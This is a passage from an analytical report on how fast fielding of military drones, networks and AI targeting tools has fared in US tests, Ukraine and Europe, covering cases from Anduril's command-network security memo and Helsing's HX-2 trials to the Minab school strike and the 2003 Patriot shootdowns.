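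The figure also combines test flights with deployments and old versions with new ones. An assessment of today's drone shouldn't count a fault that Anduril fixed in 2023 against it, or flights by the 2023 version in its favour. A useful record would list each launch with the version, conditions, purpose and result. Anduril could also use this record to support its argument that failing often leads to better weapons. If that argument is right, failures per launch under similar conditions should decrease from one version to the next.

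Anduril has become slightly more open. In November 2025 its founder, Palmer Luckey, asked his followers whether the company should share more from behind the scenes. Two days later it posted a video of its newly announced hovering drone, Omen, crashing into the dirt, with the caption "developmental learnings". Because the company chose which crash to publish, the video can't replace a complete list of failures.

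### The Army's command network

The best-documented case is Next Generation Command and Control, an Army network. In July 2025, Anduril and its partners, including Palantir, won a prototype agreement for it. Anduril later boasted that a prototype was working in a battlefield test within eight weeks.

On 5 September, seven weeks after the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025), Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo on the prototype's security. Chiulli was the Army technology official responsible for authorising it. According to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, he wrote that an enemy was likely enough to gain lasting, undetectable access that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". The memo named several faults:

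- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or job.
- The system kept no log of what users did, so the Army might never learn that somebody had misused secret information.
- Some applications from outside companies had not gone through the Army's security assessment.
- One of those applications had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code.
- Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that somebody still had to assess.

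These faults make one another worse. Suppose an enemy steals the password of a supply clerk who needs to see only fuel deliveries. Without separate permissions, the enemy could also see where the artillery is, and without a log nobody could reconstruct what he had taken. A hidden flaw in an outside application might let him in without a password.

The 25 serious vulnerabilities were found in one application. Each of the others had 200 or more items awaiting review, many of which might have turned out to be false alarms because scanning programs often flag harmless code.

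The trade publication Breaking Defense was the first to report the memo. Its story, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau), already included the Army's statement that it had reduced the risks. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the problems were part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Palantir's statement and the memo may both be correct, because the memo judged a whole network that included other companies' software.

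Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army decide which problems to fix first. He told Reuters in early October that the teams had fixed many of them within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

The schedule was tight. The Army tested the network in an experiment called Ivy Sting on 15 September, "without delay", according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. That was ten days after the memo and about eight weeks after the award, so it was probably the battlefield test Anduril boasted about. According to Garciga, at least one application still had known flaws more than two weeks later. It isn't clear whether soldiers used that application in the experiment.

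Running an exercise with an insecure network can be reasonable if it carries no real secrets and isn't connected to networks that do. Soldiers can learn whether the maps and messages are useful while engineers add the missing security controls. In one encouraging test, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado fired 26 live howitzer missions with the new software beside crews using the old system. Anduril said the crews using the old system struggled with delays while those using the new software fired in seconds. But a faster system is worth less if an enemy can read or change its data.

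Anduril's defence is fairly convincing here. An official from outside the company found the faults, described them bluntly in writing and sent them to the people who could fix them, and the prototype was not yet in general service. But that defence depends on the kind of review that a hurried buyer might skip. The company's demonstrations had shown that the network could pass a fire mission quickly, but not whether anyone else might be reading it.

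By August 2026 the Army had made such checks routine. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising command systems, said every application now went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the operational environment, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Other teams keep scanning software after installation, and Army Cyber Command has tested the network's defences. These measures directly address the problem of unreviewed applications described in the memo. Published results from an independent test attack on the finished network would be stronger evidence of its security than a description of the procedure.

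On 22 June 2026, after trials with two divisions, the Army chose Anduril to lead the network's common data layer. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) called this a move "from prototyping to delivery". The largest test of the network began four weeks later.

### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

Nearly 10,000 soldiers from the United States and four allies tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations in Project Convergence Capstone 6, held from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. A US regiment played the enemy and could choose its own tactics and jam radio signals. Temperatures reached 50.5°C, according to a British newspaper cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, or about 43°C, according to accounts based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

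The fullest account of the drones is DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), based on four days with the troops. Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, overheated when it hovered in search of targets. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett said the company had given soldiers a "cheat sheet" for when that happened. Other drones lost their connection behind ridges, and jamming disturbed the video until operators flew higher. Soldiers cooled overheating equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

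Field use also revealed problems unrelated to faulty parts. One team arrived exhausted after carrying a Neros drone, its case and 11 batteries to an observation post. After that, the team took only two batteries. A test pilot who drives to the launch site would probably never discover how tiring the full load is to carry.

The drones were also useful. One platoon lost all but one of its armoured vehicles on the first day, then stayed hidden and used a drone to find and destroy enemy vehicles in the simulated battle. Scouts said they could see further and left their vehicles less often. The scouts flying the Neros drone had no crashes there after they started using an antenna on a tripod. The water-cooled Perimeter 8 drone flew by day and night, so the heat was a problem engineers could solve.

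July heat in the Mojave is also easy to foresee. The Army has trained at Fort Irwin for decades, and engineers can test a drone in a hot chamber before taking it to the desert. The cheat sheet suggests Anduril already knew about the overheating when the exercise began, or learned of it very early. The company acknowledged the problem and said it was speeding up changes to its procedures, software and cooling hardware. It is fair to ask why soldiers had to find out how bad the problem was, although a chamber can't fully reproduce sun, dust and a soldier who needs the drone to hover for longer.

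Some of the results are hard to interpret. Bennett flew the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but this was partly because soldiers had to share the airspace, so it doesn't show that the drone couldn't have gone further. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected to the Army's new command network, but the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed either said their drones weren't connected or didn't know. The connection may have worked without their noticing, but then they probably weren't getting much from it.

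The Army kept the companies' staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone. This made the exercise more realistic and its failures harder to diagnose. Joe Ailinger of Teledyne, which makes the Rogue 1 drone, doubted a soldier's report of a 30-second lag and complained that operators had received very little training. Companies also blamed inexperienced soldiers and other suppliers' parts, according to *Тяжело в учении, нелегко в бою* (2026), a summary of American reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. They may be right about some faults, but a drone that works only for well-trained operators is a problem for an army that must train thousands of people quickly, so the Army should record "operator error" as a finding about the product too.

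Record-keeping was better than in most of the earlier cases. The Army's test command compared soldiers' complaints about the network with the network's digital logs, and observers collected comments on the drones. But the command's evaluators concentrated on the network, so the Army may have learned less about why a particular drone failed.

Military officials said better data sharing had cut the time to plan missions and brief troops by two-thirds, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*. Interia's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy* quotes Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division that used the network, as calling it ready but unfinished, and much better than in earlier tests. The first large unit should have the network by the end of 2027.

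Senior officers called the exercise a success on the day it ended and expected to send parts of the network to more units. In August the test command was still working on its results. The Army had evidence from earlier trials when it made this decision, but evaluators will find it harder to change a conclusion that officers have already announced.

### The Fury's progress from prototype to production

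The Fury is the best evidence that Anduril's method can work. The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics in April 2024 to build prototypes for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. The Fury first flew in October 2025, as DroneXL noted in its very critical article about the Altius crashes. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reports that both companies won contracts in June 2026 to build the programme's first aircraft. The process took about 26 months, including the delay from the damaged engine.

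That is fast for a military jet, but Anduril began with an existing design. It acquired the Fury in 2023 by buying Blue Force Technologies, a smaller company that had already worked on it for several years. General Atomics, a long-established maker of military drones, finished at the same time as Anduril, so the Air Force's competition deserves some of the credit for the speed.

Anduril also chose an unusual order of tests. Before the first flight, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reported that the jet would fly semi-autonomously from the start, which the company said would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process. Companies often begin with a pilot on the ground flying the aircraft by remote control, then add the autonomous software and test the aircraft again. Starting with the software avoids some of that repetition, but when something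 goes wrong, engineers have to work out whether the fault is in the new aircraft or the new software.

The Air Force awarded the contracts before testing was finished. It hadn't chosen the autonomy software that would fly the jets in service, and six other companies were still competing to develop it. The Fury had first flown only about eight months earlier. Buying aircraft this early resembles the F-35 plan that GAO criticised, although with much less money at stake. If a later test reveals a weak wing, the Air Force will have to modify the jets it has already bought. That risk is acceptable as long as pilots don't have to fly beside the jets in combat before the tests are finished.

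### Microsoft's headset

Large companies also fail. In 2018 the Army asked Microsoft to develop an augmented-reality headset that would put maps, night vision and other information in front of a soldier's eyes. In 2021 it signed a production agreement worth up to about $22 billion over ten years. The following year, soldiers who tried the headset in an operational test reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. The Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste the whole sum on a device that soldiers might not want to use.

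Congress refused most of the money the Army had requested for more headsets, and Microsoft worked on an improved version until Anduril took over in 2025.

The Army's headset isn't good evidence that the old, slow way of buying weapons doesn't work, though it is sometimes cited as proof. The Army bought it through the same kind of fast prototype agreement that the startups use, and signed the huge production deal before soldiers had shown that they could wear it for long. The V-22 Osprey is a better example of a slow programme that failed its users. It spent many years in development and still skipped most of its tests of a dangerous condition in descent.

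The headset does show why tests with ordinary troops are useful. Microsoft's engineers could measure the display's brightness in a laboratory, but soldiers had to wear the headset in the field for hours to find out that it made people sick. The test came late, but before the Army had spent most of the $22 billion.

Anduril now has a $159 million contract to develop a successor and is one of three companies with headset contracts of more than $100 million each. Soldiers tried new headsets in the Mojave in July 2026 and found shortcomings in those too. By October the Army had not decided whether to continue with the headsets.

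## How has the pressure worked in Ukraine and Europe?

In the Mojave exercise, an American regiment played the enemy for ten days, whereas Ukrainian drone crews face Russian jammers all year. Russia keeps changing the jammers, so a radio link that works well in March may be useless by May. Ukraine is therefore the strongest case for speed, because a thorough test there can take longer than the product stays useful.

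### Why drones go out of date so quickly

A small drone usually depends on radio signals from its pilot and from navigation satellites. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. Engineers can move the pilot's link to another frequency, but that helps only until Russian operators find the new one. By October 2024 Ukraine had more than 200 drone makers, and their protections kept losing effect as the jamming changed, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by CNAS (2024). IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes newer drones that rely less on radio and spot landmarks as they fly to their targets.

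Ukrainian units and workshops improve drones through repeated feedback. A crew that keeps losing drones near the same village tells the workshop what happened just before the video cut out. The workshop changes the radio or the software, and the crew tries the new version, sometimes within days. This process fails if the manufacturer doesn't listen. In the Kyiv Independent's *‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’*, Ivan Kaunov, a Ukrainian pilot who now develops drones, recalled complaining to Western companies early in the war that Russian jamming was defeating their navigation. He said one company told him to tighten the antenna.

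The Ukrainian government also rewards results. Units submit video of their strikes, earn points for the ones that officials confirm, and exchange the points for drones they choose. A company whose drones keep missing should therefore lose orders without any official cancelling a contract. But confirmed strikes alone can't show how often a drone model fails, because failed flights earn no points.

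An example shows when skipping tests makes sense. Suppose Russia changes its jamming every eight weeks, and a workshop needs two weeks to build a drone that resists the latest jamming. A unit flies 100 drones a week, and its old model now hits its target only 10% of the time. The army can issue the new drone immediately, or spend four weeks testing and correcting it first.

| Choice | New drone's hit rate | Weeks in use | Total hits in eight weeks |
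|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks of testing | 80% | 2 | 220 |
| No testing | 50% | 6 | 320 |
| No testing, with a serious fault | 20% | 6 | 140 |

The totals include hits by the old model while the unit waits. Skipping the tests is better if the untested drone hits more than a third of the time. With six weeks of testing, the new drone would arrive just as it became obsolete.

In the example, a miss only wastes a drone, which leaves out the danger to soldiers and civilians. The example also assumes that Russia changes its jamming on a fixed schedule. If Russian engineers start work on a countermeasure only after they encounter the new drone, testing delays the drone's deployment but doesn't shorten its useful life.

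### What replaces formal testing?

In late 2024 much of the testing was informal. James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones from Estonia, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine had no comprehensive national certification and that everything depended on the unit a company talked to. Foreign firms could buy a three-day package for €3,800 that included a driver, a hotel, help with customs and a unit to evaluate their drone. Most of these trials took place in Zhytomyr, a region west of Kyiv and far from the front, but a company could still advertise its product afterwards as "battle-tested in Ukraine".

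The process may have become more formal since then. In January 2026, Helsing (2026) said that Ukraine had approved its HX-2 strike drone for frontline use after tests there and had listed it in a central ordering system.

This method leads to failed missions for Ukraine. Chomsky reports that, according to Anduril, intense jamming early in the war left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. At those rates, an army uses seven to ten drones for each hit. If a drone costs $1,000, a hit costs no more than about $10,000, which is cheap if the target is a tank. A drone that costs 100 times as much has to be far more reliable or do something the cheap one can't.

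### How did American startups' drones perform?

Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. Russian jamming frustrated the soldiers who used them, and a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt a flight. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" at the time, which fits Kaunov's experience. The company says the redesigned Ghost X later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government tests of electronic warfare. Acuna, who called the first Ghost an "absolute failure", said the Ghost X had started failing too. The US government could help settle the disagreement by publishing its test results.

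Ukraine also received about 100 of Anduril's Altius drones in 2023. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), an intelligence agency that carries out drone attacks, stopped using the drones in 2024 because they lost their radio link and missed targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey claimed in March 2025 that Altius had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets".

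That month Britain announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund, to send more Altius drones to Ukraine for use in the Black Sea. In November 2025 the British defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had recently received the drones and had "expressed their satisfaction with them".

Both accounts could be true. The navy had different targets from the security service and may have had a newer version of the drone, and jamming is probably lighter over open water than near the trenches. An agency in the middle of a war gave up weapons it already had, which is good evidence that the version it used in 2024 worked badly. The British statement is weaker evidence, because it repeats a customer's opinion of drones that somebody else paid for, and the ministry that arranged the deal had a reason to repeat it. Neither account includes the number of launches or hits.

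Secrecy makes it hard to learn more. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss Anduril's equipment, citing state secrets laws, and Russia has reasons to hide its losses and exaggerate how many drones it stops. The Kyiv Independent asked five Ukrainian pilots and drone builders about Anduril, and none had seen its products at the front. That is weak evidence of failure, because 140 drones would be easy to miss when Ukraine sent about a million to the front in 2024 alone. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said 96% of that million were Ukrainian-made.

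Shield AI did better against jamming. Its cofounder Ryan Tseng said in GovExec (2024) that in June 2024 the company's V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft that takes off vertically, flew within 1,000 metres of jammers without trouble. Sceptics in NATO and the United States insisted on a trial against the real enemy. Tseng said this also succeeded, and a Ukrainian operator supported his account.

An aircraft can resist jamming and still be unreliable in other ways. *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a June 2026 Reuters investigation by Jeans, cites two people who said that more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet crashed beyond repair over 18 months. The company says the aircraft has flown 18,000 hours since 2019 and that customers have had only 10 mishaps since early 2025.

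In a whistleblower complaint, former product manager Jacob Miller accuses Shield AI of altering data in its crash reports and using the results to help win contracts, including one with Ukraine. Shield AI says his claims lack merit, and no court has decided the matter. The allegation matters because foreign buyers often have little to rely on except the company's records.

Ukrainian forces launched more than 10,000 US-made Hornet drones in the summer of 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*. That figure doesn't measure how many hit their targets, but a military under this much pressure probably wouldn't keep using a drone on that scale if it usually failed.

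### Helsing's HX-2

Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply Ukraine with 4,000 strike drones, which Germany pays for. The first model was the HF-1, which Helsing built with a Ukrainian company. Helsing then switched to its own HX-2, and says it had always planned to do so.

In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a presentation that Germany's defence ministry had prepared in November 2025. According to Kyiv Post, the presentation said that about 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in storage, and that only 25% of the HX-2s launched in frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. It also said that both models lacked parts needed for three promised AI functions: mid-flight guidance, final-approach guidance and visual target acquisition.

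Helsing said it didn't know of the presentation and rejected many of the findings, including the high rate of failed launches. The German ministry said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the document. In a statement, Helsing said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2 and that the unit that tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. These requests are encouraging, but a unit that pays nothing for a drone may ask for it even if many fail. Helsing also told reporters that it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

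A second leak, a Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry, recorded five hits in 14 cases, according to the German newspaper Welt. Militarnyi's *WELT* reports that Russian air defences caused few of the failures. The document mentioned unstable video, difficulty finding targets, and touch controls so awkward that operators had to make risky manoeuvres.

| Reported result | Origin | What it measures |
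|---|---|---|
| Close to 100% | Helsing | Hits in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya |
| 25% | German ministry presentation | Drones that launched in frontline tests |
| 36% (5 of 14) | Ukrainian document | Hits in Ukraine |
| Thousands of sorties since October 2025 | Ukrainian defence sources, cited by Janes | Combat flights, whether or not they hit |

These figures count different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A drone could hit every target on a test range in Kenya and still lose its video near Donetsk. The sample is also very small, and with five hits in 14 cases, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%. Even 65% is well below the rate Helsing reports from its trials, which suggests that the trials were much easier than combat.

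The HX-2 may have improved since. The sources cited by Janes praised its resistance to jamming around Donetsk, although analysts at the Ukrainian publication Defense Express warned that outsiders couldn't easily check this. Helsing could answer most of the doubts by publishing the number of launches and hits for each version, but it may not be free to, since the figures would also be useful to Russia.

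### Stark's Virtus

Stark, a Berlin startup founded in 2024, makes a competing loitering munition called Virtus. The company says it weighs up to 33 kilograms, takes off vertically and can fly up to 130 kilometres. In October 2025, Virtus missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British forces in Kenya and German forces near Munster, according to a Financial Times report retold by Harici. One drone crashed into woodland, and another's battery caught fire. Two people told the newspaper that Helsing's drones hit their targets 17 times in the Kenyan trial.

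Stark's reply resembled Anduril's defence of failure. "We did not crash once or twice, we have crashed a hundred times", the company said, according to The Spectator. Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* reports that the company also called the exercises experimental and said it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. A source told Resilience Media that Stark had launched only two of the four drones it brought (*At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark*). The company and the source may be counting differently. Stark's Virtus drone can land and fly again if it carries no explosive, so a "mission" needn't include a strike.

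Four misses are bad, but they don't prove that the drone was useless, since a munition that hits half the time would miss all four times in about 6% of such trials. Helsing's 17 hits are better evidence, although the reports don't give the number of attempts. Even 17 hits in 17 attempts would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%.

### What did Germany order?

Days after the missed strikes, the Financial Times reported that Germany planned to give Stark, Helsing and the established arms maker Rheinmetall about €300 million each. Together they would supply up to 12,000 drones for Germany's new brigade in Lithuania, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). That is about €75,000 per drone.

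On 25 February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved contracts with Stark and Helsing worth €268 million each, with options for up to €1 billion more per company. But a Stark executive told the news agency dpa that the first batch was worth €275 million and the whole framework €2.9 billion, of which parliament had approved €1 billion (Rhein-Zeitung's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr*). The €2.9 billion figure doesn't appear in the parliamentary record, according to Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026).

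The contracts commit Germany to less than these sums suggest. The firm orders cover only qualification, which means proving that the drones meet the armed forces' requirements (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification*, 2026). Germany can buy more only if the technology is ready and parliament provides the money. A company that failed in October could therefore get a contract in February without Germany having to buy thousands of its drones.

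By November 2026 both munitions had passed live-warhead trials at Meppen, a German weapons test centre. The procurement office expected to deliver the first ones for training before the end of the year (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The office published photographs of each drone about to hit a tank, but not the number of launches or the success rate (UA.News, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*). Without those numbers, it is unclear how well the drones performed.

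Germany is saving time by developing and testing the drones while it prepares troops to use them. As with the Fury, a late test could reveal a fault in drones already delivered, but that is tolerable while soldiers are only training with them. The brigade in Lithuania should get its drones from 2027. Denmark is moving quickly too. Its first unit had finished training on Virtus by early December 2026, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026).

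The Munich-area firm Quantum Systems makes the Vector, a drone that looks for targets but doesn't attack them. In a German trial of AI-enabled swarms, Vector flew reconnaissance for the Virtus loitering munition to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it (Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with STARK loitering munitions*). A reconnaissance drone is easier to evaluate than a munition because it normally returns with its records. But when Vector passes targets to Virtus, its mistakes can also kill people, so the army has to test the two together.

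Germany also pays for Ukrainian designs. It has ordered more than 5,000 long-range drones for Ukraine from a joint venture between Auterion, a German-American software company, and Ukraine's Airlogix, for about €300 million (Pitsuriak, in *Media*). They cost under €60,000 each, less than the drones planned for Lithuania. One of the two models can fly 1,500 kilometres. This may be the safer way to buy quickly, since Airlogix comes from an industry that has had to satisfy frontline crews.

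### The European case for haste

Europeans who argue for speed can point to an enemy much closer than China is to the United States. Resilience Media's *The lesson from Haraka Storm* complained that "while our adversaries test weapons in live combat, we debate optics". Russia is already fighting a large war in Europe, and the German brigade is in a country that borders Russian territory. This makes it easier to argue that Germany needs a usable drone in 2027 than that the United States needs a particular uncrewed jet by a particular year.

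A weakness in this argument is that buying drones quickly would not be enough. Russia learns from combat because it finds out what failed, and European armies would learn less if they treated failed trials as an embarrassment.

Europeans also worry about depending on the United States. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a study for the think tank Chatham House, finds that governments increasingly want their own military and AI suppliers, even if the technology costs more or is less mature. Dependence recently caused problems for Ukraine when SpaceX stopped its Starlink satellite terminals from working at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour. President Zelensky said this effectively stopped Ukraine's fast interceptor drones from working against Russian attack drones. Helsing has used such problems to promote the HX-2, which has its own radio link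 and doesn't need Starlink.

This is a good reason to buy European products, but it gives little reason to test them less. Independence can even take longer, since an army could often buy an existing American system before a European firm could develop a new one. But independence can also help testers. Helsing has given Germany's procurement office the source code of MissionOSBw, an operating system for future combat drones, and the German state owns the software (UA.News' *Helsing передала Німеччині ПЗ для бойових систем*). The office can therefore inspect the code without asking the company's permission, which the Pentagon often can't do with products that startups funded themselves.

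### Would Ukraine's methods work in peacetime?

Ukraine's method depends on the war, because crews fly against the enemy every day and quickly stop using drones that don't work. A peacetime army that skips formal tests gets no such feedback, so it could store a faulty drone for three years and discover the fault only in the first week of a war.

Drones can also become outdated in storage. If a radio link lasts two months against Russian jamming, an army that buys 12,000 finished drones in 2027 may find their radios outdated by 2028. It would do better to buy some drones for training, keep the production line open, and make sure soldiers can replace the radio. But Germany also needs some stock, because a war could start before a factory could increase production.

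Other countries can adopt parts of the Ukrainian approach. Steckler wants the Pentagon to discard failures quickly and reward soldiers for candid feedback, and an army can do both in peacetime. The Pentagon has also started to invite Ukrainian companies to its own trials. Six of the eight suppliers in its November 2026 contest for bomber drones were Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. One American competitor, Swarm Defense, built its prototype in two and a half weeks. That speed is impressive, but it leaves almost no time to test whether the drone will still work after a hundred flights.

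Evidence from Ukraine is most useful for a war in similar conditions. Lithuania has comparable fields, forests and winters, and it would also be fighting Russia, although Russia will have changed its jamming by then.

The Pacific is a much harder test. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so Virtus could barely cross it, and American bases on Okinawa are more than 600 kilometres from Taiwan. A drone that navigates by landmarks has none to use over open sea. Software trained on tanks in fields would have to find ships among waves and civilian traffic, and salt and damp could damage parts that survived a Ukrainian winter. China's jammers will also differ from Russia's, and the Pentagon can't expect to learn exactly how before a war.

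Repairs would also be slower. A Ukrainian crew can drive a broken drone to a workshop and collect a new antenna a few days later. A unit on a Pacific island could download new software if its communications still worked, but it would have to wait for a ship or an aircraft to bring an antenna.

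## What harm could hasty fielding do in a war or a crisis?

A drone with an outdated radio usually ruins only its own mission, but hasty fielding can also kill civilians, bring down friendly aircraft, disable a whole fleet at once, or speed up a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Many civilians have died in campaigns that used AI to choose targets, but it is hard to tell how many died because of the AI. There is no known case of two automated forces escalating a war by themselves.

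### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths from this strike and another in Lamerd (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). Of these, 22 were in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 at the school. More than 120 of the dead were children (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The US government rejects the mission's findings and had not released its own by September.

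Many people suspected AI. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Palantir's Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets that day, ten times as many as they could have before. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, which is built into Maven, ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

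Most of the reporting since then blames people:

1. The school was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school gained public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls, according to Just Security.
2. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as military. One analyst had raised concerns as early as 2019, according to a July 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). Investigators found that targeting staff missed an analyst's note because their systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder.
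3. Officers at US Central Command reportedly made the coordinates from the old data without checking recent images.
4. The Pentagon's target-development software displayed repeated warnings to check outdated intelligence again. Senior commanders ignored them, three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (KEYT).
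5. The missile hit the building it was aimed at. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact.

No published evidence shows that AI mistook the school for a military building. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Maven may still have ranked the compound or scheduled the strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets in the campaign.

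Albergotti makes the best argument against blaming AI, which is that more of it might have saved the children. Software that compares old and new satellite images could have detected the new walls, but reviewers normally requested that check only after seeing something odd. Even an internet search would have found the school.

But if CNN's sources are right, haste still contributed to the deaths, because the commanders overrode a warning to save time. Lawfare adds that AI lets bad data cause harm much faster and on a much larger scale. Suppose 1% of a list of 1,000 targets is out of date. At 100 strikes a day, about one strike on the first day is a mistake, and news of it might lead officers to recheck the remaining 900 targets. At 1,000 strikes a day, all ten mistakes happen before anyone can learn from the first.

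### Gaza

Evidence from Gaza suggests that permissive rules, as well as software errors, can cause harm. In April 2024, two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that used surveillance data to rate how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army relied on it after finding it about 90% accurate in a sample. If that sample was representative, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

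The officers also said that, early in the war, the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior fighter. Even with every target correctly identified, 100 such strikes could have killed 1,500 to 2,000 civilians without breaking this rule. The New York Times later reported that an October 2023 order let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, so there is more evidence for the rule than for the details of the software.

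The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. No independent investigator has published an examination of the software or its logs.

A death in such a campaign can have three kinds of cause, and often more than one applies:

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| AI error | Software wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter | Better software and testing |
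| Human error | An analyst leaves a school labelled as a base | Better records and checks |
| Permissive rule | Officers correctly identify a fighter and bomb his family's home | A stricter rule |

Outsiders often can't tell what caused a strike to go wrong, and sometimes the military can't either. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, asked about a man's death after American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A military spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can calculate how often AI-supported strikes go wrong compared with others.

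### When approval becomes a formality

Israeli officers who used the AI targeting system Lavender said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked, mainly to check that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon used this way would still count as semi-autonomous.

The most obvious problem is the lack of time to review each target. If 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, each target can get nearly five hours of review when there are 100 a day, but less than half an hour when there are 1,000. Officers review many fixed targets before a war starts, so the real shortage may be smaller. The shortage is worst for targets that the software finds during the fighting.

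The way software presents a target can matter as much as the time a reviewer has to check it. The reviewer might see a label, a high priority score and a finished legal justification. He can approve the strike just by agreeing, but he needs evidence that may not be on the screen to reject it. He also rarely learns that he approved a mistake, because investigators may never visit the site, so nothing corrects his trust in the software.

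Jack Shanahan, who set up the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of relying too much on machines and cutting short human review. Military Times reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Army analysts managed 84%. At 60% accuracy, a reviewer who approved everything would be wrong about four times in ten, though the figures may not describe the current version.

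People can also approve bad targets without any AI. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the Minab strike was a failure of basic targeting standards. He said outdated images were common and that targeting staff should treat them only as a starting point.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented attacks by an automated weapon on its own side happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and involved the Patriot, an American air defence system. Its software classifies aircraft and missiles by how they fly, and its crew can approve each launch or let it fire automatically. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal, a method called identification friend or foe.

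On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait. A British inquiry described what went wrong:

1. The Tornado's transponder did not answer, probably because of a power failure.
2. The Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required.
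3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only an indirect link to headquarters.
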